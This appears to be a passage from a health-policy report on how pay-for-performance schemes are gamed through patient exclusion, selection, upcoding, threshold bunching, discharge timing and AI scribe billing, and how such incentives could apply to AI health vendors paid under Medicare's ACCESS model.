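Doran and colleagues studied the scheme's first year and found that the median practice had excluded 6% of patients. A practice's exclusion rate predicted its reported achievement better than anything else they examined, and a 1% increase in exclusions was associated with a 0.31% increase in achievement. A few practices seemed to have got high scores by excluding large numbers of patients. Healthcare Economist's *Pay for performance programs in the United Kingdom* (2009) quotes the study's main results.

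Their 2008 study of 8,105 practices and 65 activities was more reassuring. *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2008) reports their conclusion that gaming was rare. The median exclusion rate was 5.3%, and they estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. Doctors excluded few patients from targets that only required a measurement and more from targets that required a treatment. Honest doctors would likely produce this pattern, because more patients have a reason to avoid a drug than a blood pressure check. But doctors who excluded patients when a target was hard to meet would produce it too, so the pattern alone does not show whether doctors were gaming the scheme.

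*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that the patients doctors excluded were slightly more likely to be old, poor and ill with several conditions, and more likely to die in the following year. Sensible exclusions would produce the same pattern, since dying patients have little to gain from a cholesterol target. But a payer that looks only at the remaining patients will not notice if the excluded patients' care gets worse.

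### Doctors who leave

An organization can also change which patients it has by changing its doctors. Markovitz and colleagues studied accountable care organizations (ACOs) in Medicare's Shared Savings Program. Doctors whose patients were in the most expensive 1% had a 30% chance of leaving their ACO, compared with 14% for doctors whose patients' costs were in the middle.

In the researchers' standard analysis, ACOs seemed to save $118 per patient per quarter. The researchers then tried to remove the effect of doctors joining and leaving ACOs by using the share of nearby doctors who belonged to one. That share affects whether a patient ends up in an ACO but supposedly has nothing to do with how ill the patient is. The new estimate was a $5 increase in spending, with a plausible range from a saving of $51 to an increase of $62.

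According to Medical Xpress (2019), the study could not determine whether ACOs had pushed out expensive doctors or the doctors had left because they could not or would not cut costs. ACO managers can see the costs attributed to each doctor, so they could have pushed out the expensive ones deliberately.

In *Spending Reductions in the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, McWilliams, Zaslavsky and colleagues rejected the conclusion that the savings were an illusion. Some of them had produced the earlier estimates of savings, so they had a stake in the answer, but several of their objections are strong. The $118 is about 5% of spending, whereas an earlier study had found savings of only 1.1%. They argued that the larger figure came from a model that ignored differences between ACOs and other providers from before the programme. Accounting for those differences would shrink the estimate even if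 no ACO had dropped a doctor.

They also showed that very ill patients move in and out of large medical groups that are not in the programme. Medicare assigns patients to whichever group provides most of their primary care, and ill people see many doctors, so their assignment changes often. An ACO also gains little by dropping an expensive practice, because Medicare recalculates the benchmark without it. It could gain by persuading a doctor to bill through a different practice. McWilliams and colleagues accept that some gaming has probably occurred, but they saw no clear evidence that it was costly.

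The earlier studies avoided the problem by keeping each ACO's original list of providers, including those who later left. A payer can do the same with patients. If an AI vendor's result includes everyone who enrolled in January, the vendor cannot improve it by losing patients in March.

### Selection without a refusal

A surgeon who avoids difficult patients has to turn them down, but software can change who enrols without anyone being refused. Suppose a vendor tries a longer sign-up form, and it puts off 10% of the easier patients in the earlier example and half of the harder ones. Of the 700 who remain, 345 succeed, so the success rate rises from 45% to 49%, and a product team that judged the form by that rate would keep it.

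Advertising lets a vendor select patients more precisely. While the vendor's success rate is between 25% and 50%, an easier patient brings in about $173 and a harder one about $86, so the vendor can afford to spend twice as much to reach the easier one. Online platforms will look for people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2023 that the therapy company BetterHelp had given Facebook its clients' e-mail addresses for this purpose, among others. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. It was looking for more customers rather than those most likely to recover, but a vendor could look for the latter by giving a platform a list of its most successful patients.

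An advertising platform may skew the audience even if the vendor doesn't ask it to. Ali and colleagues (2019) ran job advertisements on Facebook, all targeted at the same broad audience. Facebook's system predicted who would respond, and it showed the advertisements for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was about 85% women and those for lumber jobs to one that was about 90% men.

Selecting patients by their prospects requires predicting who will recover. Chekroud and colleagues (2016) used 25 pieces of information from patients to predict whether an antidepressant would lead to remission, with about 65% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 60% in a separate trial. Ewbank and colleagues (2021) found that what patients typed during online therapy was related to whether they improved. It is less clear how well the first few messages to an app would predict recovery.

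Even a weak prediction can raise the vendor's payment. Suppose the vendor has room for only 500 of the 1,000 applicants, and its software sorts them into easier and harder cases with 65% accuracy. The 500 it labels as easier include 325 easier cases and 175 harder ones. Their success rate is 49.5%, so the vendor earns 99% of the full payment instead of the 90% it would earn from 500 applicants chosen at random.

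Prediction models often fail on new groups of patients. In 2024, Chekroud and colleagues found that models that worked well in one schizophrenia trial did no better than chance in others. This problem is less of an obstacle for a vendor, because it only has to predict results for its own product and can retrain the model every month.

A vendor might also try to predict which patients will drop out. Karyotaki and colleagues (2015) pooled data on 2,705 people in trials of self-guided online programmes for depression. People with less education were 26% more likely to drop out, those who also had anxiety were 18% more likely, and men were 8% more likely. Younger people also dropped out more often. A system that learned to avoid probable dropouts could therefore avoid people with less education, even if it was never given data on education.

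The same predictions can help patients. Forsell and colleagues (2019) used early data from an online insomnia programme to identify people for whom treatment was likely to fail, then randomly assigned them to standard or adapted treatment. The adapted treatment cut the odds of failure by about two-thirds. A vendor with this kind of model has to decide whether to spend more on the people the model flags or stop sending them reminders. No published evidence shows that a health care vendor has used such predictions to avoid patients, but few outsiders could detect it.

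### Starting points and risk adjustment

ACCESS measures patients from their own starting point, so vendors have less reason to avoid the sickest. A vendor may even prefer patients who start at 22 on the PHQ-9 to those who start at 12, because both need the same five-point drop and the higher scores are expected to fall further through regression to the mean.

The rule still leaves differences between patients with the same score. Someone who starts at 15 on both questionnaires has to improve on both, while someone who starts at 15 for depression and 3 for anxiety only has to improve on depression and stay below 10 for anxiety. A vendor would prefer the second patient, and would also prefer someone whose depression began after a divorce last spring to someone who has been ill for twenty years.

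Risk adjustment can correct for some of these differences. If Medicare knew which of the 1,000 people in the first example were harder to treat, it could expect 45% of the full group to succeed and 50% of the selected group. The vendor would match expectations in both cases and gain nothing from leaving people out. But if the difference is something Medicare does not record, such as living alone, Medicare would expect 45% from both groups, and the vendor that selected its patients would look 5 points better than expected. ACCESS will adjust only its public results this way, not its payments, and McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* lists the flat payment amounts among the concerns about the model.

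Taiwan's payment scheme for diabetes shows that adjusting for differences between patients is useful but has limits. Doctors could choose which patients to enrol. In *Impact of pay-for-performance on mortality in diabetes patients in Taiwan*, enrolled patients had a death rate 24% lower than others over about five years. After adjustment for 35 characteristics, the gap shrank to 11%, which could easily be due to chance. *The effect of pay-for-performance program on infection events and mortality rate* found that enrolled patients were younger and had less heart failure and stroke, though they had had diabetes for longer. Even after the researchers matched the groups on such characteristics, 4.1% of enrolled patients died from infections, compared with 7.6% of the others. That is a very large benefit for a programme of regular check-ups, and selection may explain part of it, because patients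 had to complete the first year to count as enrolled and the frailest were probably the least likely to do so.

Dranove and colleagues explain why doctors can select patients despite risk adjustment. A database may record that a patient has diabetes, but the surgeon can see how bad it is. Surgeons may also avoid very ill patients even when the adjustment is right on average, because results for such patients vary more and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's ranking.

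Adjusting payments for patients' health can also change which patients a plan seeks. Suppose Medicare pays a private plan $8,000 for every member, and people with diabetes cost $10,000 on average. The plan will try to avoid them. If Medicare raises the payment for diabetes to $10,000, the plan no longer loses money on the average diabetic member. But a member with mild diabetes might cost only $6,000, so the plan's profit on that member rises from $2,000 to $4,000. *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (2011) found that, after risk adjustment, Medicare Advantage insurers selected less on the characteristics in the payment formula and more on those outside it.

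An AI vendor could take this further than an insurer, because it may know how a patient sleeps, writes and responds to reminders, while the payer's formula uses only diagnoses and ages. A more detailed formula would narrow that gap, but it would also make more of the payment depend on what the vendor records about its patients, which would give the vendor a reason to make them look sicker.

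## Recording, coding and timing around payment thresholds

Private Medicare plans already have a reason to make their members look sicker. Medicare multiplies a base payment by each member's risk score, which averages about 1 and rises with the diagnoses that doctors record. Until a recent revision, diabetes without complications added about 0.11 to the score and diabetes with complications about 0.30. With a base payment of $12,000 a year, a plan would receive about $2,300 more for a diabetic member if a doctor recorded nerve damage in the feet, whether or not anyone treated the damage.

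Upcoding means recording patients as sicker, or services as more complex, in a way that raises payment. Some upcoding is fraud, but economists also use the word for recording accurate diagnoses that nobody would have written down if they had no effect on payment.

### How much sicker members look in private plans

Private plans could have higher average risk scores without upcoding, because different people choose private and traditional Medicare. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Between 2006 and 2011, private enrolment grew much faster in some counties than in others. If healthy people switch to private plans, the average score in each group changes, but the county's average does not, because its population is the same. The county's average should rise only if the same people get higher scores after they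 switch.

Suppose a county has 10,000 people on Medicare with an average risk score of 1.00, and 2,000 of them move to private plans that record 6% more illness. The county's average rises to 1.012. Geruso and Layton found such increases where private enrolment grew. The part of the score based only on age and other demographic facts, which insurers cannot change, showed no such increase. They concluded that private plans produced risk scores 6% to 16% higher than traditional Medicare would have produced for the same people. The difference was largest where the insurer and the doctors belonged to the same organization, presumably because those insurers can more easily get their doctors to record more.

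A plan can collect too much without reporting anything false. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record depression only in serious cases, and these patients cost $2,000 a year more than others. Medicare's formula then adds $2,000 for depression. A plan that asks every member about their mood will also correctly diagnose mild cases that cost only $500 extra, and it will receive $2,000 for each of them, which is $1,500 too much.

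Finding more illness could still help patients if treatment followed, but often there is no sign that it did. In 2024, the health department's inspector general estimated that plans had received $7.5 billion for 2023 for diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments, many done in members' homes, and in related chart reviews. No other record from that year showed care for those conditions.

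The latest official estimate of the total cost is in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC projects that private plans' risk scores will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Medicare cuts all the plans' scores by 5.9% to correct for this, which leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion. The gap before correction was 14% in 2024 and has narrowed mainly because Medicare revised the formula, for example by paying about the same for diabetes with and without complications.

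The same cut applies to plans that code cautiously and plans that code aggressively. A plan that records illness just as traditional Medicare does loses 5.9%, while one that records 20% more still gains about 13%. MedPAC found eight organizations above that 20% level in 2024, but 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was less than the cut. A plan that codes modestly therefore has less money for dental care and other benefits that attract members.

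The size of the gap is in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts it at only 1.5% to 2%. If a gap of that size remains after the correction, it would still cost roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year at MedPAC's rate. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, by contrast, argued that CMS's proposed correction for 2027 was probably too small. MedPAC itself says the available data are often not enough to separate fuller records from fraud and other causes.

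### Readings that pile up at the target

Upcoding affects the whole range of patients, but when payment depends on a single cut-off, only values near it need to change. Those changes leave a pattern that outsiders can look for.

Under Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework, a patient with high blood pressure counted towards the target if the last reading was 150/90 or less. Carey and colleagues (2009) examined readings from British practices around the time the scheme began and found that doctors had become more likely to record systolic values just under 150.

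England's ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that government inspectors found a spike at eight minutes in some services' response times, with very few calls just after it. In accurate records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. The inspectors also found that about a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Services differed in when they started the clock and in which calls they classed as life-threatening, and the share of calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

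A bunching test measures such a spike. The analyst counts the cases at each value, sets aside those near the cut-off, and fits a smooth curve through the rest. The curve estimates how many cases would fall near the cut-off if the cut-off had no effect. In this invented example, the target is 150 or less.

| Last systolic reading | Expected patients | Actual patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
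| 141–145 | 120 | 122 | +2 |
| 146–150 | 100 | 148 | +48 |
| 151–155 | 82 | 36 | −46 |
| 156–160 | 66 | 62 | −4 |

About 50 patients whose readings should have been just above the threshold have readings just below it. Rounding could produce some of this even without a payment, since doctors who read a dial often round to the nearest ten, and 150 meets the target. The analyst should also look at readings from before the target existed, or from patients it doesn't cover.

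The test shows that the target affected the readings, but it doesn't show how. A nurse who saw 154 may have written 148. She may have taken a second reading and recorded that one, which can be good practice because first readings tend to run high. Or a doctor may have raised the dose only until the reading reached 149, in which case the patient's blood pressure actually fell. These cases look the same in the table. To tell them apart, the payer could have someone else measure a sample of the patients.

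The spike in ambulance response times is easier to interpret, because a crew can hurry through traffic but can hardly aim to arrive at seven minutes and fifty seconds. The inspectors also had evidence of altered times.

The test also misses any change that affects everyone equally. If a vendor's cuffs all read 5 points too low, or a pleasant conversation before the PHQ-9 lowers every patient's score by a point, the whole curve shifts but stays smooth.

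A payer could run a bunching test on ACCESS by counting the depressed patients whose scores fell by exactly 5 points, but an honest vendor could also have many such patients. Medicare accepts early results, so the vendor might submit each patient's first qualifying score, and if patients improve gradually, many of those scores will be exactly 5 points down. The quarterly scores that vendors must keep submitting would be better evidence. A patient who has really improved should score about as low the next time, while one whose true score is still 11 but who scored 8 by chance should average 11 again. If a vendor's patients regularly scored 3 points higher after qualifying, the payer would have reason to ask why.

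### Discharge on the paying day

Payment rules can also change the care itself, even when every record is accurate. American long-term care hospitals treat very ill people who need weeks of hospital care, such as patients on ventilators. Medicare paid these hospitals a limited amount for a short stay and a much larger lump sum once the stay reached a threshold number of days, which varied with the patient's condition. Like the 16-day rule for remote monitoring, this made a large payment depend on a single day.

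*Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) found that payment jumped by about $13,500 at the threshold and that discharges rose sharply just after it. The extra patients discharged then were healthier than those discharged at other times, which suggests that hospitals had kept some patients who were ready to leave. Eliason and colleagues (2018) found that such delays were more common at for-profit hospitals and at hospitals acquired by leading chains.

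Einav and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the timing of discharges affected deaths, even though many of these patients die. But patients who were well enough to leave spent extra days in hospital, and Medicare paid for them. The researchers estimated that a different payment schedule could save Medicare about $2,100 per admission, or 5%, without making the hospitals worse off.

An AI vendor could similarly time care around a test. ACCESS requires a cholesterol result at the start and end of the year for patients with high cholesterol. Because statins lower cholesterol substantially within about a month, a vendor might send most of its pill reminders in the weeks before the final test. The result would be accurate, but the patient might go most of the year with little protection.

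### Notes and billing codes written by AI

The best data on AI and medical records come from tools that write notes and bills rather than deliver care. An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. Coding tools search notes and test results for diagnoses and services that a hospital or practice can bill for. Both can raise payment without changing what the doctor does for the patient.

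*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who adopted AI scribes with colleagues who did not. The study covered 1,565 doctors and nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. According to UCSF, adopters produced 5.8% more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work. The increase was worth about $3,044 per doctor per year at Medicare rates. Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, so only about half of the increase came from more billing per visit. Doctors were not randomly assigned scribes, so those who wanted one may have differed from the rest.

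Other organizations report larger effects. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), an account of an October 2026 PHTI report, says one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. DHInsights reports that clinicians using a scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 11% more work units and 14% more of the diagnoses that affect risk scores per visit.

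Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift towards more expensive visit codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. AI scribes were not yet common at the start of that period, and the national rules for choosing visit codes changed in 2021, so scribes cannot explain all of the shift.

Insurers have published much bigger totals. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports an estimate by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, that AI-assisted coding added $942 million to its members' costs through 2025. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that about 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for a hospital stay. For example, software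 can spot anemia after major bowel surgery from a single blood test, and adding that diagnosis can move the stay into a higher payment category. The association found no matching change in patients' care.

Insurance claims don't normally show whether a person or a program suggested a diagnosis, so the association had to infer AI's role from billing patterns. The sums are also small relative to the number of people covered. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million In Higher Inpatient* describes an earlier Blue Cross analysis that attributed $663 million in hospital costs to AI coding over three years among about 62 million members, or less than $4 per member per year. The same analysis linked at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to more aggressive coding.

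The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' conclusion unsubstantiated and argues that hospitals are treating older, sicker patients. It attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to such patients. A change in patients could explain a gradual rise in recorded illness, but it would less easily explain a sudden rise at one hospital just after it bought a coding tool.

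The more persuasive defence is that doctors used to leave things out of their notes. A doctor with fifteen minutes per patient may discuss diabetes, low mood and a sore knee but write down only the diabetes. If an AI scribe records all three, the bill rises because it was previously too low. *Policy brief*, published in npj Digital Medicine, makes this point and also reports that scribe companies have begun to advertise higher revenue as well as less paperwork. Trilliant Health also thought fuller documentation was the likely explanation for its results. Its research chief told TechTarget that the tools are better at following billing rules and may be "pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how companies tune them.

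Both are probably happening, and totals cannot show how much of each. Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher quoted by HFMA, the association of health care finance managers, described the same difficulty in telling more complex care from higher spending. An auditor could compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits, but GAO warns that some tools don't keep recordings, and without them the auditor has only the note the software wrote.

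Fuller notes can also cost a payer money for no extra care, just as accurate diagnoses do in private Medicare plans. Insurers set their fees when doctors routinely left things out of their notes, so if every doctor records everything, insurers pay more for the same visits until they lower the fees. Companies that sell billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). They have a point, though they also profit from that system.

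Some insurers have begun to cut payments without waiting for better evidence. In October 2025, Cigna started to lower many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher code, and Aetna Better Health conducts similar reviews, according to DHInsights. A doctor who treats complicated patients but writes short notes could lose money under such a policy without ever having used AI, and so now has a reason to buy an AI scribe. Axios reported in April 2026 that insurers and providers in a PHTI working group agreed that billing intensity had risen, but good data for 2025 did not yet exist.

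### Raising the starting point

A vendor paid for improvement can gain as much from a high first score as from a low last one. ACCESS requires depressed patients' PHQ-9 scores to fall by at least 5 points. A drop from 15 to 11 is one point short, but either a first score of 16 or a last score of 10 would meet the requirement. Baseline inflation is any increase in the starting value that doesn't reflect worse health.

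A vendor can get a high first PHQ-9 score without false answers. CMS gives vendors 60 days after a patient joins to submit the first score, which is enough time for four readings two weeks apart. Each score must reach CMS within 15 days, so a vendor can't wait for all four and choose the highest, but it can repeat the reading until a score is high and submit that one.

Suppose a patient's true score stays at 15 all year, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows the chance of a 5-point fall if the vendor could choose freely among its readings. The 15-day rule limits that choice, so the actual chances are slightly lower.

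| First score | Last score | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | One reading | 4% |
| Highest of four | One reading | 11% |
| One reading | Lowest of four | 11% |
| Highest of four | Lowest of four | 32% |

If a payer fixed the date of the final score but let the vendor choose the first score, the chance of a false success would still be 11%, nearly three times the chance with a single reading at each end.

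Baselines can also rise for good reasons. Many people play down their symptoms with a stranger, and may answer more honestly after a chatbot has talked with them patiently for a week. Scribe companies make a similar defence, and it leaves the payer with the same difficulty. If the patient later becomes less candid or tires of the questions, the score will fall even if the patient is no better.

Each year in ACCESS starts with a new baseline, so a vendor can be paid twice for the same 5 points. Suppose a patient's score moves between 20 and 15 as the depression worsens and eases. The vendor reports a 15 in the eighth month as an early success. By the start of the second year, the patient is back at 20, which becomes the new baseline. The next time the score reaches 15, the patient counts as a success again if the anxiety target is also met. A vendor whose patient stayed at 15 would have a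 harder second year, because that patient would have to reach 10.

Laboratory results are much harder to fake, but vendors may be able to choose among them. For a patient with diabetes, CMS accepts an HbA1c result up to a year old as the baseline, including one from another clinic's records. Its payment paper gives no rule for choosing between two valid results. Suppose a patient's HbA1c was 9.1% in January and 7.9% in June, after the family doctor prescribed a new drug, and a vendor enrols the patient in July. To meet the target, HbA1c must fall by 1 percentage point or end below 7.5%. If the vendor submits the January result as the baseline, the patient has met the target before the vendor does anything. The one-year limit, read literally, also applies to final results, so a good value from the first months of treatment could count at the end.

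The track for chronic pain pays only for improvement, so a worse baseline score always helps the vendor. For many patients, vendors can use two scales, one measuring how much pain interferes with daily life and the other measuring physical function. The patient has to improve by 2 points on each, although both have a standard deviation of 10 in the general population. If each scale had a reliability of 0.9, which is good for a questionnaire, a single reading would have a typical error of about 3 points. A patient whose condition hadn't changed would have roughly a one-in-three chance of improving by 2 points on a given scale, and a one-in-nine chance of doing so on both if the errors were unrelated. Patients must also report that their pain intensity has not risen by more than 2 points out of 10, so a patient in slightly more pain can still count as a success.

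### Which measures are hardest to alter

A measure is harder to alter when someone other than the vendor produces it and keeps a copy. CMS requires cholesterol and HbA1c results to come from accredited laboratories, approved testing devices or established record networks. It requires blood pressure readings to come from cuffs that transmit them directly, but it cannot get depression scores from sources like these.

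| Measure | Who produces it | What the vendor can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c and cholesterol | Usually a laboratory | When to test and which valid result to submit |
| Blood pressure from a connected cuff | The patient's device | The day, the time and how long the patient rests first |
| Hospital admissions in claims | The hospital | Whether the patient seeks care |
| Diagnoses in claims | Whoever bills for the visit | How many conditions to look for and record |
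| Weight from a home scale | The patient | Clothing, time of day and the number reported |
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | The patient, through the vendor's system | The day, the preceding conversation and how often to ask |

Claims appear twice in the table because they contain two kinds of information. They record events such as hospital admissions, which involve a bed, a bill and many witnesses. They also record diagnoses, which are partly judgements about what to write down, and the hospital may be paid more for writing down more. A payer that trusts claims because the vendor didn't submit them should still be careful with the diagnoses.

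The period a measure covers also affects how much the timing of a test can change the result. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, so one careful week before the test changes it only a little. The PHQ-9 covers two weeks, and a blood pressure reading covers a few moments. Averaging three blood pressure readings reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for taking all three on the same unusually calm morning.

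An auditor who doubts an HbA1c result can check it with the laboratory, and a blood pressure cuff's log shows when each reading was taken. A stored depression questionnaire can prove that a patient chose "several days", but not that the answer was accurate. Lu checked Maine's reported abstinence against drunk-driving arrests. For depression, the closest equivalent is a second interview, done by someone the vendor doesn't pay and soon enough after the first score that the patient's mood has had little time to change.

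## What pay-for-performance did for patients, and whether it carries over to AI

A payer might tolerate some gaming if its payments also made patients healthier. Doctors and hospitals have worked under pay-for-performance for more than twenty years. Researchers have most closely studied Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework for family doctors and an American penalty for hospitals whose patients are soon readmitted.

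### What British patients got

Recorded care was already improving before the British scheme began in April 2004, and it continued to improve afterward. Campbell and colleagues (2009) reviewed patients' notes at 42 English practices, twice before the scheme and twice after. In the scheme's first year, care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than the earlier trend, but care for heart disease did not. By the third year, improvement had slowed for all three. Patients also reported slightly less continuity of care.

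Measuring the payments' effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, compared 23 paid and 19 unpaid activities at 148 English practices with their earlier trends. The share of diabetic patients who had a cholesterol test rose from 57% to 76% in the two years to 2002–03. By the scheme's third year it was 93%, which counts as a shortfall because the earlier trend projected 96%. This comparison is harsh because practices had little room left to improve.

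In the first year, performance on 22 of the 23 paid activities rose above its earlier trend, by as much as 38 percentage points. Five of the six largest gains were in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy and which nobody outside the practice checks. After three years, 14 of the 23 were still above trend.

Unpaid care also kept improving, but more slowly than before. By the third year, unpaid tests and measurements were 5.6% below their predicted level overall, even though they had started from the lowest base of any group and had plenty of room to rise. Multitask theory predicts this shortfall when paid and unpaid work compete for a doctor's time. But the scheme covered the whole country at once, which left no outside practices for comparison, and progress might have slowed anyway.

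*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) brings together the studies that had enough data to estimate a trend. The table gives their median differences from trend, in percentage points.

| Kind of measure | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
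| Complex tasks, such as diabetic eye or foot screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure control | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Measures never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 | n/a |

The last column covers a partly different set of measures, which makes the losses look too large relative to the gains. Across the 14 groups of measures with data on both gains and losses, the median gain after three years of payment was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after payment ended was 3.9 points. Blood pressure control and similar outcomes, which are the measures most like those ACCESS pays for, barely improved beyond their existing trends.

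The effect on deaths was too small to detect. In *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance*, Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016) studied deaths before the age of 75 from chronic diseases that the scheme targeted. They compared Britain with a weighted mix of 11 other countries that had closely matched its death rate before 2004. After the scheme began, Britain had 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a year than the mix, with a plausible range from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. A simple comparison with all 27 high-income countries in the study would have given an effect of 12.8 fewer deaths, mostly because Britain's death rate had already been falling faster than elsewhere.

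The scheme may still have saved lives. A fall of 3.7 per 100,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer deaths a year, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that their method might miss a real effect. The incentive payments cost about £5.9 billion over seven years, or roughly £400,000 for each death prevented if the fall was real. The evidence on emergency admissions is more hopeful. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which admissions that good care under the scheme might have prevented fell by about 8% relative to other admissions by the third year, though other policies were also meant to reduce them.

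Poor design may explain part of the disappointing result. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* analyzed 28 of the scheme's measures and found that payments were not higher for the work expected to help patients most.

### When the payments stopped

England stopped paying for some measures in 2014, and Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 12 of them at 2,819 practices. Recorded performance fell immediately on all 12 but hardly changed on six measures that kept their payments, which suggests that payment had not built lasting habits.

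The largest fall, 62 percentage points, was in recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure. Doctors could have stopped giving the advice or only stopped recording it. But thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid also fell, by 12 points, and those results enter the record automatically, so some care must have stopped too.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, which gives a better comparison. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, measured how far the two countries had diverged after three years. Scotland had fallen behind by 40 points on care plans for serious mental illness and by 23 points on diabetic foot checks, both of which doctors record by ticking a box. It had also fallen behind by 10 to 19 points on blood pressure control and 2 to 5 points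 on blood sugar control. The differences in vaccination and heart medication were 4 points or less, and chance could explain them.

This pattern suggests that much of the fall reflected changes in recording. Practice computers store prescriptions and laboratory results automatically, but a doctor can type a blood pressure reading into the free text of a note, where the measure doesn't count it. A patient with no counted reading appears to have uncontrolled blood pressure.

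Results for diabetic patients give a rough estimate of how much of the fall in blood pressure control came from changes in recording alone. On the looser targets, their blood pressure control fell by 10.4 points and their blood sugar control by 5.0. If actual care slipped equally for both, the extra 5.4 points, about half of the fall in blood pressure control, came from a change in recording. The same calculation with the stricter targets (12.7 and 3.4 points) gives nearly three-quarters. Blood pressure care may have slipped more than blood sugar care, which would make both estimates too high.

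*Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) found that the uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks among people with serious mental illness changed immediately when the scheme stopped paying for them, and again when it resumed payment.

### The American penalty for readmissions

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program was created by a 2010 law. Since October 2012, it has cut Medicare's payments to hospitals that have more readmissions within 30 days than Medicare would expect for equally ill patients. It first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty is now 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care.

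Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) reported that the adjusted readmission rate for the three conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8% between 2007 and 2015. The rate for other conditions also fell, from 15.3% to 13.1%, so something besides the penalties probably contributed. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no larger fall at hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients, although they had more money to lose. Even so, a hospital might change its discharge routine for all patients to avoid a small penalty or a bad reputation.

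Part of the fall in risk-adjusted readmission rates came from hospitals recording more of their patients' illnesses. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 heart failure patients are readmitted, and Medicare's formula predicts 20 from their recorded illnesses. If the hospital also starts to record their kidney disease, the formula might predict 22. The hospital now looks 9% better than expected, although the same 20 people were readmitted.

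Something similar happened nationally in January 2011, when Medicare began allowing more secondary diagnoses on each hospital claim (studied in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*). Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that this change accounted for about 48% of the apparent fall in readmissions for the three conditions. After they corrected for it, the remaining fall was no longer clearly larger than the fall in their comparison groups. Hospitals may have produced this effect simply by filling in a longer form, without gaming anything.

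Later changes in coding look more deliberate. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* found a shift towards more severe billing categories between 2012 and 2016. Among diagnoses with three levels of severity, the shift was most noticeable for heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease, all of which the programme covers. But a more severe category also raises the payment for the stay, so hospitals had a reason to use it even without the penalty.

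The measure also leaves out patients who return but are treated in the emergency department or kept for observation without a formal admission, as Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*. Wadhera and colleagues (2019) counted every kind of return and found that the total rose slightly between 2012 and 2015, even as readmissions fell.

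### Did the penalty cost lives?

The most serious charge is that hospitals avoided readmitting people who needed hospital care. Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied about 115,000 Medicare patients with heart failure. After the penalties began, the 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. In a study of about 8 million hospital stays, Wadhera and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge rose faster than before for heart failure and pneumonia. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away.

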